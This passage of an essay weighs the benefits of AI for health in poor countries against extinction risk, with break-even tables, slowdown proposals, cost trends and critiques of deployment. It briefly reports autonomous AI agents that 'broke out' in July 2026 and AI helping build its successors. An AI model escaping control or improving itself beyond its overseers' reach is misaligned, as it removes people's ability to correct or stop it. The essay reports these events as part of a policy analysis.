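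This assumes that poor people get the new medicine when everyone else does. Bostrom's paper sets aside the question of who benefits most, and the usual delay of 10 to 15 years before vaccines reach poor countries gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Someone in Niger who has to wait 15 years longer than someone in Norway has less to gain from an early launch, but faces the same chance of extinction at launch.

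He also notes that waiting does less harm if death rates fall without superintelligence, whether through ordinary medicine or less advanced AI. He doubts that less advanced AI would cut death rates quickly, because new medicines need trials and time to spread. But if Gates's clinic tools work well, fewer people would die during the wait, which would weaken the case for rushing to superintelligence at least slightly.

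### A worked example with child deaths

Gates bases his case on child deaths in poor countries, and neither Jones nor Bostrom calculates how much extinction risk would be worth accepting to prevent those deaths alone. The example below illustrates such a calculation, which Gates has not made himself.

Suppose faster AI would prevent a fifth of the 4.8 million child deaths a year, and a slowdown would postpone that by five years. The cost of the slowdown would be

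*4.8 million × 1/5 × 5 = 4.8 million lives*

Extinction would kill about 8.3 billion people. If going faster adds a probability *x* of extinction, the expected loss is *x* times 8.3 billion. The two losses are equal when

*x = 4.8 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.06 percent*

or about one chance in 1,700. If going faster adds more risk than that, it costs more lives than it saves.

Counting years of life rather than lives strengthens the case for speed somewhat, because a child who survives gains more years than the average person would lose. The table uses 65 years for each child saved and Bostrom's figure of 40 years for everyone else.

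| Share of child deaths prevented | Length of delay | Children's lives lost to the delay | Break-even added risk, counting lives | Break-even added risk, counting years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 2 years | 1.9 million | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| One fifth | 5 years | 4.8 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| Half | 10 years | 24 million | 0.29% | 0.47% |
| All | 10 years | 48 million | 0.58% | 0.94% |

Even if AI could prevent every child death and a slowdown delayed this by ten years, the benefit would not justify an added extinction risk of 1 percent. Assuming that AI could prevent a fifth of these deaths is already generous, because many of the children die for lack of drugs, oxygen or a nearby hospital. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would justify a 1 percent risk in the five-year example only if each child saved counted about 17 times as much as anyone else.

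The two-year row roughly matches the delay Amodei has in mind. If the extinction risk from AI is only 1 percent and two more years of safety work would cut it by a tenth, the delay would remove 0.1 percentage points of risk, more than four times the break-even figure of 0.02 percent. Someone who puts the risk at zero, as Andreessen does, would see no gain from waiting. And if a slowdown let careless developers take the lead, as Gates feared in 2023, it could raise the risk and also lead to more child deaths.

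Disasters short of extinction change the numbers only a little. Gates has spoken of events that could kill a billion people. The 4.8 million lives in the main example would balance an increase of about 0.5 percentage points in the chance of such an event.

The benefits have to reach far more people before they can justify risks of several percent. If AI prevented half of all deaths worldwide, at every age, and a slowdown delayed this by two years, about 62 million more people would die and the break-even risk would be 0.75 percent. Slower ageing would be a much larger benefit, since every living person would gain from it. Bostrom's figure of 33 percent assumes 20 extra years each, and his 97 percent assumes 1,400. So anyone who defends a race at a 5 or 10 percent risk of extinction by pointing to dying children is relying on other benefits, mostly longer lives for people who are not poor.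 Gates hasn't made that argument. The child deaths he writes about are a strong reason to spend money and get tools into clinics quickly, but a weak reason to accept even a small added risk to everyone, including those children.

### People who have not been born

These break-even figures leave out future generations. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every later life. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this lost future is a large part of what makes extinction so bad. If 100 billion people would otherwise be born, the break-even risk in the five-year example falls from 0.06 percent to about 0.004 percent. The children saved would have descendants too, but this offsets only part of the change, because families tend to have fewer children when more of them survive.

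Bostrom himself made the best-known version of this argument in his 2003 article "Astronomical Waste", which showed that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, doesn't withdraw this. In the preface to a version he posted on an online forum, he says he had planned to analyse humanity's long-term survival as well, but set that aside to keep the paper from growing even longer, and that the work "might never get done".

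The choice can change the best launch date by decades. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival doesn't count ordinary deaths as a reason to hurry, because humanity survives them. On this view, waiting is dangerous only because of other extinction risks, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Suppose, for illustration, that those add up to 0.1 percent a year and that safety research still removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. The best time to launch is then when the AI risk has fallen below 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, this takes 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model.

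This approach doesn't always lead to extreme caution. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of launching AI against the other dangers that build up during a delay, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept even larger risks, which may bear on how a laboratory or a leader would choose.

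When Jones gave the future more weight, the acceptable risk fell if AI only made people richer. But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose above 90 percent, because all future generations would live longer too. That result assumes the only choice is between adopting the technology now and never having it. If people can wait 20 years and then adopt a safer version, later generations would still live longer and would lose almost nothing from the delay.

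Some philosophers reply that a person who is never born is not harmed, so nobody should risk or sacrifice living people for the sake of merely possible ones. On this "person-affecting" view, which Bostrom's paper adopts without arguing that it is the whole truth, extinction is bad because it kills those who exist. The view is awkward for Gates's argument, though, because most of the children who will die before the age of five during the next five years have not been born yet, and counting only people alive today would leave them out.

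A looser version counts everyone who will be born whatever people decide about AI. It includes those children but leaves out the distant generations whose existence depends on humanity surviving, so it probably fits the cost-of-delay argument best.

Governments rarely give weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and some people take this as a reason to accept Bostrom's approach. But governments also give little weight to living people in other countries, which Gates has spent 25 years trying to change.

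## The view that these benefits do not need a race at the frontier

Andreessen, Jones and Bostrom all assume that slower progress at the frontier means later benefits. Many people who want a slowdown reject that assumption for most of what Gates hopes to bring to clinics, schools and farms. They think advice, tutoring and forecasting can run on existing models, so poor countries could have those benefits while laboratories slow down.

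If this view is right, delay does much less harm. In the worked example with child deaths, a two-year delay led to 1.9 million deaths. If existing models could deliver three quarters of the benefit anyway, the delay would lead to about 480,000 deaths, and the added extinction risk that would balance those deaths would fall from 0.02 percent to about 0.006 percent. The harm from delay therefore depends heavily on which benefits need stronger models.

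### What the slowdown campaigns would leave alone

The pause the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 covered only training. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that people could keep using systems already on the market. In the letter, it looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the rewards of existing systems and society would have time to adapt.

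The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence with no fixed end date. According to the wording given in *The perpetual technological cage*, the ban would last until scientists broadly agree that development can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement lists 71,390 signatures and opens by acknowledging that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". The organisers' announcement, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, said the signatories wanted controllable tools for health, energy and education.

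People inside the companies joined in during 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the means for a slowdown. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because studying the dangers of those models was like learning human psychology from bacteria. He changed his mind because AI was now helping to build its successors and because of the Hugging Face incident. Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis called the essay's direction correct but thought the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

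The executives have offered little so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a legal waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve the next one. Michael Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, put the proposed period at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will wait 14 days, and it has delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. Olle Häggström found this nearly worthless. He had compared Amodei's first plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85.

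These proposals would delay Gates's programme by very different amounts. Six weeks is short compared with the 10 to 15 years that vaccines used to take to reach poor countries. A ban on superintelligence could postpone for decades any cure that only superintelligence could find. But none of the campaigners asks companies to withdraw models that clinics already use.

### Aguirre's case for tools

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, has made the fullest argument that people can have the benefits without the race. In the "Engineering the future" chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he proposes prohibiting AI systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. He thinks a system with one of these properties is usually easy to manage, while a system with two can be very useful but needs much more care. He calls any system that lacks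 the full combination "Tool AI".

Nearly everything Gates wants for poor countries would count as a tool. A model that answers a nurse's questions is general and capable, but it responds only when she asks, and she decides what to do. Software that maps fields or scores a child's reading is narrow. Gates's free virtual doctor would also qualify as long as it only gave advice, but it would move towards Aguirre's forbidden zone if it began ordering tests, sending ambulances and following up with patients on its own.

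Aguirre thinks people have barely begun to use the systems they have, so they would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping short of the most dangerous ones. Medical researchers could still work faster with good tools. He concedes that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He answers that waiting, unlike losing control, is reversible, and that almost everyone can still enjoy the rewards later.

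"Almost everyone" is too generous. About 62 million people die each year, so a ten-year wait would leave out some 600 million people, and Bostrom's whole argument is about them. The claim better supports waiting a year or two. Aguirre is also cautious about his own alternative, answering "a clear...maybe" when asked whether people can manage tools this powerful. He would restrict the public release of powerful models, which could deprive developers in poor countries of software they can download and adapt.

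Part of his argument is out of date. He judged tools manageable if they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of the time, but he was writing before the autonomous agents that broke out in July 2026. A freeze at today's level would therefore keep some systems that come close to the combination he wanted to forbid. Clinics and farms don't need these, so a rule could restrict those systems without restricting the useful ones.

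### Sorting Gates's hopes by the models they need

The table sorts Gates's main uses by whether today's models are capable enough. Only trials can settle whether a capable enough tool improves anyone's health or schooling.

| Use | Are existing models capable enough? | Main obstacle besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, records and stock planning | Yes, in well-served languages | Speech data, electricity, training |
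| Advice to a health worker who makes the decision | Mostly | Local guidelines, drugs, referral |
| Advice to a patient with no health worker | Partly | Somebody to act on a warning |
| Tutoring and reading assessment | Yes, for basic subjects | Devices, teachers' time |
| Crop diagnosis, field maps, weather forecasts | Yes, often with specialised models | Money for seed and treatment |
| Voice services in languages such as Yoruba | Not reliably | Recordings and transcripts |
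| New drugs and vaccines | Partly | Trials, manufacturing, delivery |

The case for the "yes" rows is strong. Models as capable as the one that convinced Gates in 2022 are now cheap and widely available. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less. A district hospital could buy a computer that runs a better model than the one Gates saw.

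The hardest row in the table is advice to patients who have nobody else. A mother alone with a feverish baby may not notice an absurd suggestion from software that a nurse could catch. Reliability therefore matters most in the places with the fewest staff, where Gates sees the greatest need. He wrote in January 2026 that AI medical advice was not quite good enough yet. Stronger models have come out since, but when Epoch AI tested six of them on its own office work in November, none met the standard it expects of an employee (*Our latest work*). Office work is not medicine, but the result is a reason to doubt that models can yet give advice about a sick child without supervision. A slowdown would probably delay this use more than any other in the table except new drugs.

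### Do newer models close the language gap?

Newer models have clearly helped with written text. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included results on a broad multiple-choice exam, machine-translated into 26 languages. GPT-4 scored about 86 percent in English and 79 percent in Swahili, while GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored 70 percent in English. The new model therefore did better in Swahili than the old one had in English, even though OpenAI hadn't built it specifically for Swahili.

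GPT-4 did worse in South Asian languages. Its two lowest scores were 67 percent in Marathi and 62 percent in Telugu, the only languages in which it fell below its predecessor's English score. Some of the gap may come from bad translation of the questions. Still, ARMMAN chose Telugu as one of the two languages for its pregnancy tool, and 62 percent would have been a poor starting point.

The cheap models that poor countries are most likely to run had a larger gap. In 2024 a team led by David Adelani published IrokoBench, a test that human translators produced in 17 African languages. The best open model scored less than two thirds as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The one-year lag that Epoch AI found for open models probably understates the wait for Hausa speakers, because the benchmarks behind it are mostly in English. Translating the questions into English first helped some large open models,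 so good translation may be a way to get more from existing models.

These results are two or three years old, and frontier models have advanced a great deal since. But even after three years of enormous spending on general models, Yoruba speech recognition still makes too many errors to be usable, because there are too few Yoruba recordings to learn from.

Stronger general models understand more written languages, so a slowdown would delay some benefits there. But for speech, which matters most to people who can't read, the Gates Foundation's language-data grants would probably do more than another generation of frontier models.

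### When better advice can't help

A model's correct advice helps a patient only if people understand it and the clinic can act on it. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives the right advice 90 percent of the time, the health worker and patient understand it 70 percent of the time, and the clinic has the necessary drug or a way to reach a hospital 50 percent of the time. If these are independent, the advice leads to the right treatment in about 32 percent of cases.

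| Improvement | Patients who get the right treatment |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Model right 99% of the time, up from 90% | 35% |
| Advice understood 90% of the time, up from 70% | 41% |
| Clinic can act 70% of the time, up from 50% | 44% |

In this invented example, a nearly perfect model adds three percentage points and better supplies add more than twelve. A clinic with full shelves and bad diagnosis would gain more from the model than from supplies. But supplies are short in many places. The World Health Organization, the World Bank and two other agencies reported in 2023 that about 15 percent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa had no electricity. Schools and farms have similar limits, such as shared tablets and seed that farmers can't afford.

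People who want to go faster could reply that very advanced AI might also fix the supply problem, by making economies grow so fast that clinics can afford everything they need. Jones modelled this growth. Such a benefit is possible, but much less certain than a phone that helps a nurse next year, and it depends on the growth reaching Malawi.

### New drugs and vaccines

The new medicines Gates hopes for are the best argument against the view that existing models are enough. More capable AI could propose better drug candidates and might plan and interpret experiments that human researchers would never try. If Amodei is right about cures, poor countries would gain most from those for malaria, tuberculosis and the complications of premature birth.

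Some of this work already uses specialised software. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is far better at its task than any person, yet it can't hold a conversation or pursue a goal. Aguirre counts narrow scientific systems like this among the tools he would keep. Laboratories could continue to improve them during a slowdown that applied only to general models.

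The other reason for doubt is that the rest of the process is slow. A tuberculosis vaccine called M72/AS01E protected about half of the adults who received it in a trial whose first results appeared in 2018. The final stage of trials began in 2024, with funding from the Gates Foundation and Wellcome. It will take several years and up to 20,000 volunteers, because researchers have to wait for people to fall ill. Most of the six years in between went to finding money, a manufacturer and an organisation to run the trial, a delay that more intelligence might have shortened a little.

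A slowdown in frontier AI would delay some new medicines, but probably by less than the length of the slowdown, at least while clinical trials remain the main bottleneck. The delay would matter more if AI found hundreds of excellent drug candidates at once, or learned to predict trial results well enough to replace part of a trial.

### Why old capability gets cheap

Supporters of faster development reasonably reply that today's cheap models exist because companies spent huge sums at the frontier, so halting frontier development could end the price falls that make AI affordable for clinics.

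Luke Emberson and David Roodman measured the cost of reaching a given score with AI on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. They found that since 2023 it has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The prices of electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing never fell that fast. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

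Other measurements give different rates, because the answer depends heavily on the task:

- Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, an earlier study, found yearly falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold, and warned that the fastest might not last.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It also cites another study in which the cost of solving problems from a mathematics competition fell only about threefold.
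- *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* compared models on unusual programming problems. GPT-4 cost about $0.60 a task in June 2023, and an open model later matched its score for $0.0014.

None of these tests measures the cost of correct diagnoses in Hausa. That cost has probably fallen more slowly because fewer companies compete to provide them.

Better chips explain only a small part of the trend. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the company's P100 did in 2016, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. That is an improvement of about 1.5 times a year over roughly nine years. The rest of the 13-fold fall comes from better training methods, more efficient software, competition, and distillation, in which small models learn from the outputs of large ones.

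Most of that depends to some degree on frontier spending. Epoch AI found that the cost of training the largest models grows about 3.5-fold each year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The Gates Foundation's planned annual AI budget, about $500 million, would cover less than five days of Anthropic's computing at that rate. No charity could have paid for the progress that made these tools affordable. Gates's programme therefore benefits from a race he would prefer to slow.

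### Prices during a slowdown

This reply is right about the past but matters less for the future, because some uses are already so cheap that further price drops would hardly change them.

A nurse who asks 30 questions a day for 300 days a year asks 9,000 questions, which would cost $3.60 a year at four hundredths of a cent each. Real consultations cost more because they involve long conversations, speech, photographs and patient records. If they cost 100 times as much, the annual cost would be $360. The table shows what both annual costs would be after two years at different rates of price decline.

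| Price decline | Short text questions, per nurse per year | Long consultations, per nurse per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.60 | $360 |
| 1.5-fold a year (better chips only) | $1.60 | $160 |
| 3.2-fold a year (the slow result in *The Price of Progress*) | $0.35 | $35 |
| 13-fold a year (Epoch AI's average) | $0.02 | $2 |

For short text questions the cost difference is trivial, especially beside the $50,000 per clinic in Horizon1000's budget. For long consultations it is substantial. If Rwanda equipped all of its 60,000 community health workers, it would pay about $10 million a year with better chips alone, and under $150,000 if prices kept falling at Epoch AI's rate. That difference would matter to a poor country's health ministry. But $10 million is about 2 percent of what the foundation plans to spend on AI each year, so donors could cover it if the tool worked.

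Prices would probably keep falling, and faster than in the chips-only row. Engineers could still make existing models more efficient, and Aguirre expects companies to work more on smaller, specialised systems once they can't build bigger ones. Laboratories that trained less would also free chips to run the models they already have. Chip designers would still have plenty of customers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

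Weaker competition or a financial crash could push prices up. Any coordinated slowdown requires rivals to cooperate, and The Business Times noted that antitrust enforcers might not allow it. Companies that agree on how fast to build could find it easier to agree on what to charge, so governments would have to allow the slowdown while policing price-fixing. A crash is a risk because roughly 40 percent of the American stock market depends on belief in AI's success, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It could cut investment in chips and data centres for years, though it might also leave a lot of computing power for sale at low prices.

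A slowdown would also limit how good the cheap models become. Open models would keep catching up with the frontier for about a year and then improve only as fast as the frontier did. A two-year slowdown would therefore delay more reliable medical advice at an African clinic by up to two years, though the models available at the start would already be much better than the one that impressed Gates in 2022.

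## The view that poor countries carry the risk of untested tools

Most people who want to slow frontier AI development would still allow existing models in clinics and classrooms. Other critics object to early deployment itself. They think poor countries would be trying out software that nobody has shown to work there, with little protection if it fails, on terms set largely by foreign companies and a private foundation.

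An early version of this objection appeared in BMJ Global Health in November 2023, three months after the foundation announced its first round of AI grants. In *The Gates Foundation's new AI initiative*, Shaffer, Alenichev and Faure (2023) wrote that the foundation had long favoured "magic bullet" technical fixes for problems with historical and political causes. They warned that the "unfettered imposition" of language models on fragile health systems risked "doing far more harm than good". They also wrote that they were not Luddites, and that new tools had often made life better for people who had access to and control over them.

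"Imposition" was a harsh word for 48 small grants that researchers in poor countries had competed to win. The charge is more serious against Horizon1000, which involves 1,000 clinics.

### Advice designed for other patients

Medical software that works well in rich countries can work badly in poor ones. Bain and Njei (2025), in *Equitable intelligence for Africa*, described skin cancer algorithms that were trained mostly on pictures of light skin and perform poorly on African patients. Kakraba, Agyemang and Srivastav (2026), in *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health*, described pneumonia software designed for rich countries that misses cases in sub-Saharan Africa because patients there often also have malaria. Gavi's *Future-proofing AI in health* noted that health tools based on language models with open access to the internet consistently cite American medical sources by default,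 so a nurse could be advised to order a scan that no hospital in her district offers.

The foundation replies that its tools will follow local rules. According to Zawya's *Gates, OpenAI to drive AI adoption by health clinics* (2026), the medical information in Horizon1000 will match national clinical guidelines. That should stop the software from recommending a drug the country doesn't use, but it would not help if the software mistakes pneumonia for malaria. Only tests on local patients can find such errors. The foundation is paying for these tests through EVAH, its evaluation programme, but Wellcome, a partner in EVAH, concedes that the limited evidence makes it hard to know which tools are ready.

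Horizon1000 starts with clinics that already have staff, so Gates's comparison between AI and no care at all doesn't apply there. The software has to make a nurse better at her job, which is harder than improving on no care.

Bain and Njei warn that failing to invest in AI would also widen disparities. They want African researchers to train models on African data, and they propose an index that would score each tool on whose data it uses, how fair and transparent it is, who oversees it and who shares in the benefits. Bain works at the African Population and Health Research Center in Nairobi, which helps run EVAH, so at least one critic's institution is already involved in the testing.

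### Who answers for a wrong answer

Suppose an app tells a nurse that a feverish child can safely go home, and the child dies that night. The family could blame the nurse, the ministry that adopted the app, the firm that built it, the American company whose model it runs on, or the foundation that paid for it. According to the UN Development Programme's *Where the AI arc bends* (2026), AI spreads faster than institutions can adapt where public systems are weak, leaving responsibility unclear and people with few ways to challenge a decision or get a mistake corrected.

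Gates promises that the tools will only support health workers. That keeps a person in charge, but it may also leave her with the blame. Her employer can fault her for following bad advice or for overriding good advice, even though a busy nurse has little time to check it.

Regulators in poor countries also have limited capacity. By the end of 2024, the World Health Organization had judged only eight African regulators, including Rwanda's, to have stable and well-functioning systems for overseeing medicines or vaccines. Those ratings don't cover software, which needs different skills to assess and changes far more often than a drug.

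The best reply is that patients in poor countries have little protection now. A tired nurse without an app also sends sick children home, and their families rarely get any redress. But her mistakes affect only her own patients, while a flaw in shared software can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of clinics on the same day. Developers can also correct shared software everywhere at once, if clinics keep records and someone looks for patterns in them. UNDP therefore treats ways to report errors and recall a faulty tool as basic conditions for using AI at scale.

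Someone also has to decide how many errors are acceptable. Trevor Mundel, the foundation's head of global health, wrote in an article on Microsoft's website that communities should be able to determine the safety of these tools and "acceptable thresholds for system bias". That would let the people who bear the risk decide how much of it to accept. For the principle to have much effect, communities would have to be able to refuse tools that the foundation considers good enough.

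### Control of patients' data

Kakraba and colleagues at Tulane University in New Orleans describe current practice as "digital colonialism", in which data flows from poor countries to companies that own the resulting models. They cite the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when scientists quickly sequenced virus samples from patients and shared the results. This helped to produce vaccines, but African institutions got little of the intellectual property. *Between the hype and harm*, a review of research on AI and marginalised groups in sub-Saharan Africa, found the same worry in several of its sources, which noted that institutions in rich countries develop many of the tools Africans use.

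Some of the charges go further than the evidence. Kakraba and colleagues write that records from Nairobi clinics that tested an AI assistant went to OpenAI to train and refine its models. They give no source for the training claim, and OpenAI's standard terms for business customers say that it doesn't train on their data unless they agree. Even if OpenAI didn't train on the records, sensitive records may still leave the country.

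ICTworks' *Twenty Finance Ministers Have Leverage. One Does Not* pointed out that the Horizon1000 announcements don't specify where the computers that process patients' symptoms will be, or who will own a model that Rwanda has adapted with its own records. A government could settle both questions in a contract before the first clinic opens.

The most intrusive recent arrangements involve the United States government, not the Gates Foundation. *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid* (George, 2026) reports that 34 countries had signed American health agreements by August 2026. Uganda's agreement gives American officials real-time access to nine national health data systems for seven years, although it calls for aggregated data without personal identifiers. American senators asked whether companies could use such data to train AI, and the State Department would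 not discuss their letter. A spokesperson said that neither the government nor private companies receive information that identifies patients. In Kenya, opponents have challenged a similar agreement in court. These cases suggest that a country short of money for medicine cannot easily refuse a request for data.

Gates agrees that countries should control their own data, and developers have practical ways to limit what leaves the country:

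- **Removing identities.** In South Africa, the developer Audere sends outside models only data without names or other identifiers and keeps identifiable records encrypted on local servers, according to Think Global Health's *The Ethics of AI-Driven Health Projects in Africa*. It uses only language models whose owners promise not to train on the data.
- **Federated learning.** Each hospital trains a copy of a shared model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model. A central server averages the changes and returns an improved version. Hospitals in eight African countries are using this method to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis.

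Federated learning needs capable computers in every hospital, and it protects records only during training. A nurse who later types a question to a model hosted in Virginia still sends the patient's symptoms there.

Patients' consent is harder to protect than their stored data. The foundation promised in its 2023 principles that patients would have a way to opt out, but a patient whose only nurse uses the software for every visit may have to choose between sharing her data and going home untreated. She would have a real choice only if the nurse could see her without using the software.

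### When the free credits end

For decades, rich countries often required recipients to spend aid on goods from the donor country. OECD estimates suggest that this "tied aid" raised project costs by 15 to 30 percent, George notes, and the organisation spent years pressing its members to stop. She thinks AI partnerships could bring it back in a subtler form. A ministry that accepts credits for one company's models isn't obliged to stay with that company, but its data systems, routines and staff training gradually come to depend on it.

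Anthropic's half of its partnership with the foundation consists of credits and technical support. If the same penalty applied to these, $100 million of them would be worth about $77 million to $87 million in cash. That loss is fairly modest, and a ministry that could not otherwise afford the tools might gladly accept it. The ministry would have a bigger problem if it could not switch away from the tools when the price rose.

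Most of the criticism on this point concerns a separate agreement, signed in February 2026, in which Anthropic offered Rwanda training, tools and credits for health, education and government software. Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, said in Devex's *Is Anthropic building Rwanda’s AI future — or its dependence?* that the deal was about adoption, not local capacity, and used the phrase "market capture". Sofi (2026), in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda’s Government. But Who is Accountable?*, asked who would answer if Anthropic retired a model, changed its prices or handled data differently. No outside body had to review the agreement. Sofi compared the danger to reliance on Huawei, the Chinese company that built about 70 percent of Africa's 4G network, which many governments now find too expensive to replace.

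The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. Replacing a phone network means taking down equipment on thousands of towers, but a developer can often switch an app to another language model by changing some software. Switching would be much easier if the ministry owned its patient records, its written instructions to the model and a set of test questions for checking a replacement, and much harder if Rwanda had spent years adapting one company's model and could not take the adapted version elsewhere. Companies also retire their models, often within a year or two, so a clinic may have to move to a version no one has tested there, even if it never changes supplier.

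Rwanda's government presents the agreement as a way to align AI with its national priorities. Sofi accepts that Rwanda is making "a calculated bet" as a country that wants to attract technology companies early, and he expects real benefits for its health workers and students. He proposes public disclosure, outside review, and standard terms on prices and retired models, none of which would stop the deployment.

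The foundation has also responded to the worry. One of its directors told Reuters that governments' fear of being locked in had shaped its focus on public goods, George reports, and the language datasets from its work with Anthropic will be open to everyone. Open datasets would help a ministry change suppliers, but it would still need money for its bills when the grants end. The foundation will close in 2045, so every ministry that relies on it will need another source of money by then.

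### A private funder's priorities

*Rethinking global health financing* called the achievements of Gates and other large donors "undeniable" but criticised a system in which a few wealthy donors set priorities far from the people who are ill. *Quid Pro Quo?* made a similar point about the Gates Foundation's influence as American aid shrinks, because the foundation both shapes agendas and persuades governments to add their own money. A health ministry that agrees to an AI programme also commits nurses' training days and officials' time that it can't then use for other work.

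One way to test whether AI is a country's own priority would be to offer each clinic the same $50,000 in cash and see how many bought AI. Some would probably buy a vaccine refrigerator or hire another nurse. Others might choose the software, since at least some African governments want AI for their own reasons. According to Adegoke, Rwanda's health minister, Sabin Nsanzimana, has called AI the third great discovery to transform medicine, after vaccines and antibiotics. Treating Rwanda as a passive victim of the foundation would ignore what its government says.

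Rhodri Davies, who runs the website Why Philanthropy Matters, had a different complaint about Suzman's 2026 letter, summarising the foundation's plan in Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates CEO* (2026) as "more of the same, but quicker and with added AI". He also noted that many of the tools are largely untested and that the letter did not address the politics behind the aid cuts. Amir Pasic, dean of Indiana University's school of philanthropy, defended the letter as "ambitious and measured" and said the foundation could not abandon the expertise it has built up.

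### Can AI make up for lost aid?

At Davos in January 2026, a year after the American aid cuts began, Gates told Reuters, "Using innovation, using AI, I think we can get back on track." TRT World reported that he thought a typical clinic visit could be about twice as fast and much better. Suzman told Bishop that AI can't replace the lost billions, which seems to contradict Gates.

Both statements can be true, because Gates was talking about progress in health and Suzman about money. If AI made clinics efficient enough, fewer children could die even though the money never came back. The question is how much more efficient they would have to be.

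The table shows how much more a country would need to get from its remaining health budget to make up for the 26.9 percent fall in health aid, assuming its government's own spending stayed the same.

| Share of health spending that came from aid | Fall in total health spending | Extra results needed from each remaining dollar |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| One third | 9.0% | 9.9% |
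| One half | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| Three quarters | 20.2% | 25.3% |

A gain of 3 percent seems possible for a country that relied little on aid. A country that got half its health money from donors would need a gain of more than 15 percent across its whole health system, including the parts where software can do little. The countries most dependent on aid would also find it hardest to introduce AI. *Digitalisation of medicine in LMICs (sub-Saharan Africa)* warned that the closure of USAID, the American aid agency, threatens the digital health programmes that AI tools would rely on.

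Faster visits would help only if staff time was the main limit. Suppose a clinic has enough nurses and drugs to treat 100 patients a day, then loses 27 percent of its drugs. Doubling the speed of visits would let its nurses see 200 patients, but the clinic could still treat only 73 of those who need drugs. AI might stretch the supply a little by keeping malaria drugs for people who have malaria. Many visits, such as checks during pregnancy, need mostly time and advice. Gates said Horizon1000 would probably focus on pregnant women and people with HIV. Pregnant women could benefit a good deal from better advice, but people with HIV also need drugs every day for life, and donors pay for much of that treatment.

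The sums also favour Suzman's view. The cut removed about $14 billion of health aid in one year, while the health share of the foundation's AI commitment is about $200 million a year. To make up for the cut, each of those dollars would have to achieve as much as about 70 of the lost ones. Adegoke described the idea that AI could compensate for the cuts as untested. Audere, a developer with every reason to promote AI, wrote in Think Global Health that AI "cannot and will not erase funding gaps".

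*Structural Barriers and the Future of AI in Global Health* argued that many diseases persist because of weak political will and unfair funding, even though effective treatments exist. Suzman has said much the same about the deaths of children in 2025, writing that the world still knew how to save them but "it just wasn't prioritised", according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation CEO Warns Global Health Progress Is Reversing*. If he is right, better software addresses only part of the problem, and a minister in a rich country could use the promise of AI as an excuse for further cuts. Suzman told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the foundation's role had never been to fill gaps left by governments.

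### Jobs and the gap between countries

Poor and middle-income countries could also lose income because of AI, even if every clinic tool worked. In the Philippines, call centres and other outsourcing firms employed about 1.8 million people and earned about $38 billion in 2024, around 8 percent of the country's economy. If AI took a quarter of that business, the country would lose about $9.5 billion a year, or 19 times what the Gates Foundation plans to spend on AI annually in all countries. The quarter is only an illustration, since outsourcing firms may use AI to win new work.

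Gates's proposed tax on AI tokens and robots would do little for those workers. If an American bank replaced a call centre in Manila with a chatbot, the American government would collect the tax and spend it on retraining Americans. The tax might slow the replacement slightly, but the Manila workers would get none of the money unless rich countries agreed to share it, and Gates's published proposals don't appear to include such a plan. His forecast that AI will do more good than harm in the poorest countries is easier to believe for Malawi, which has few such jobs to lose, than for the Philippines.

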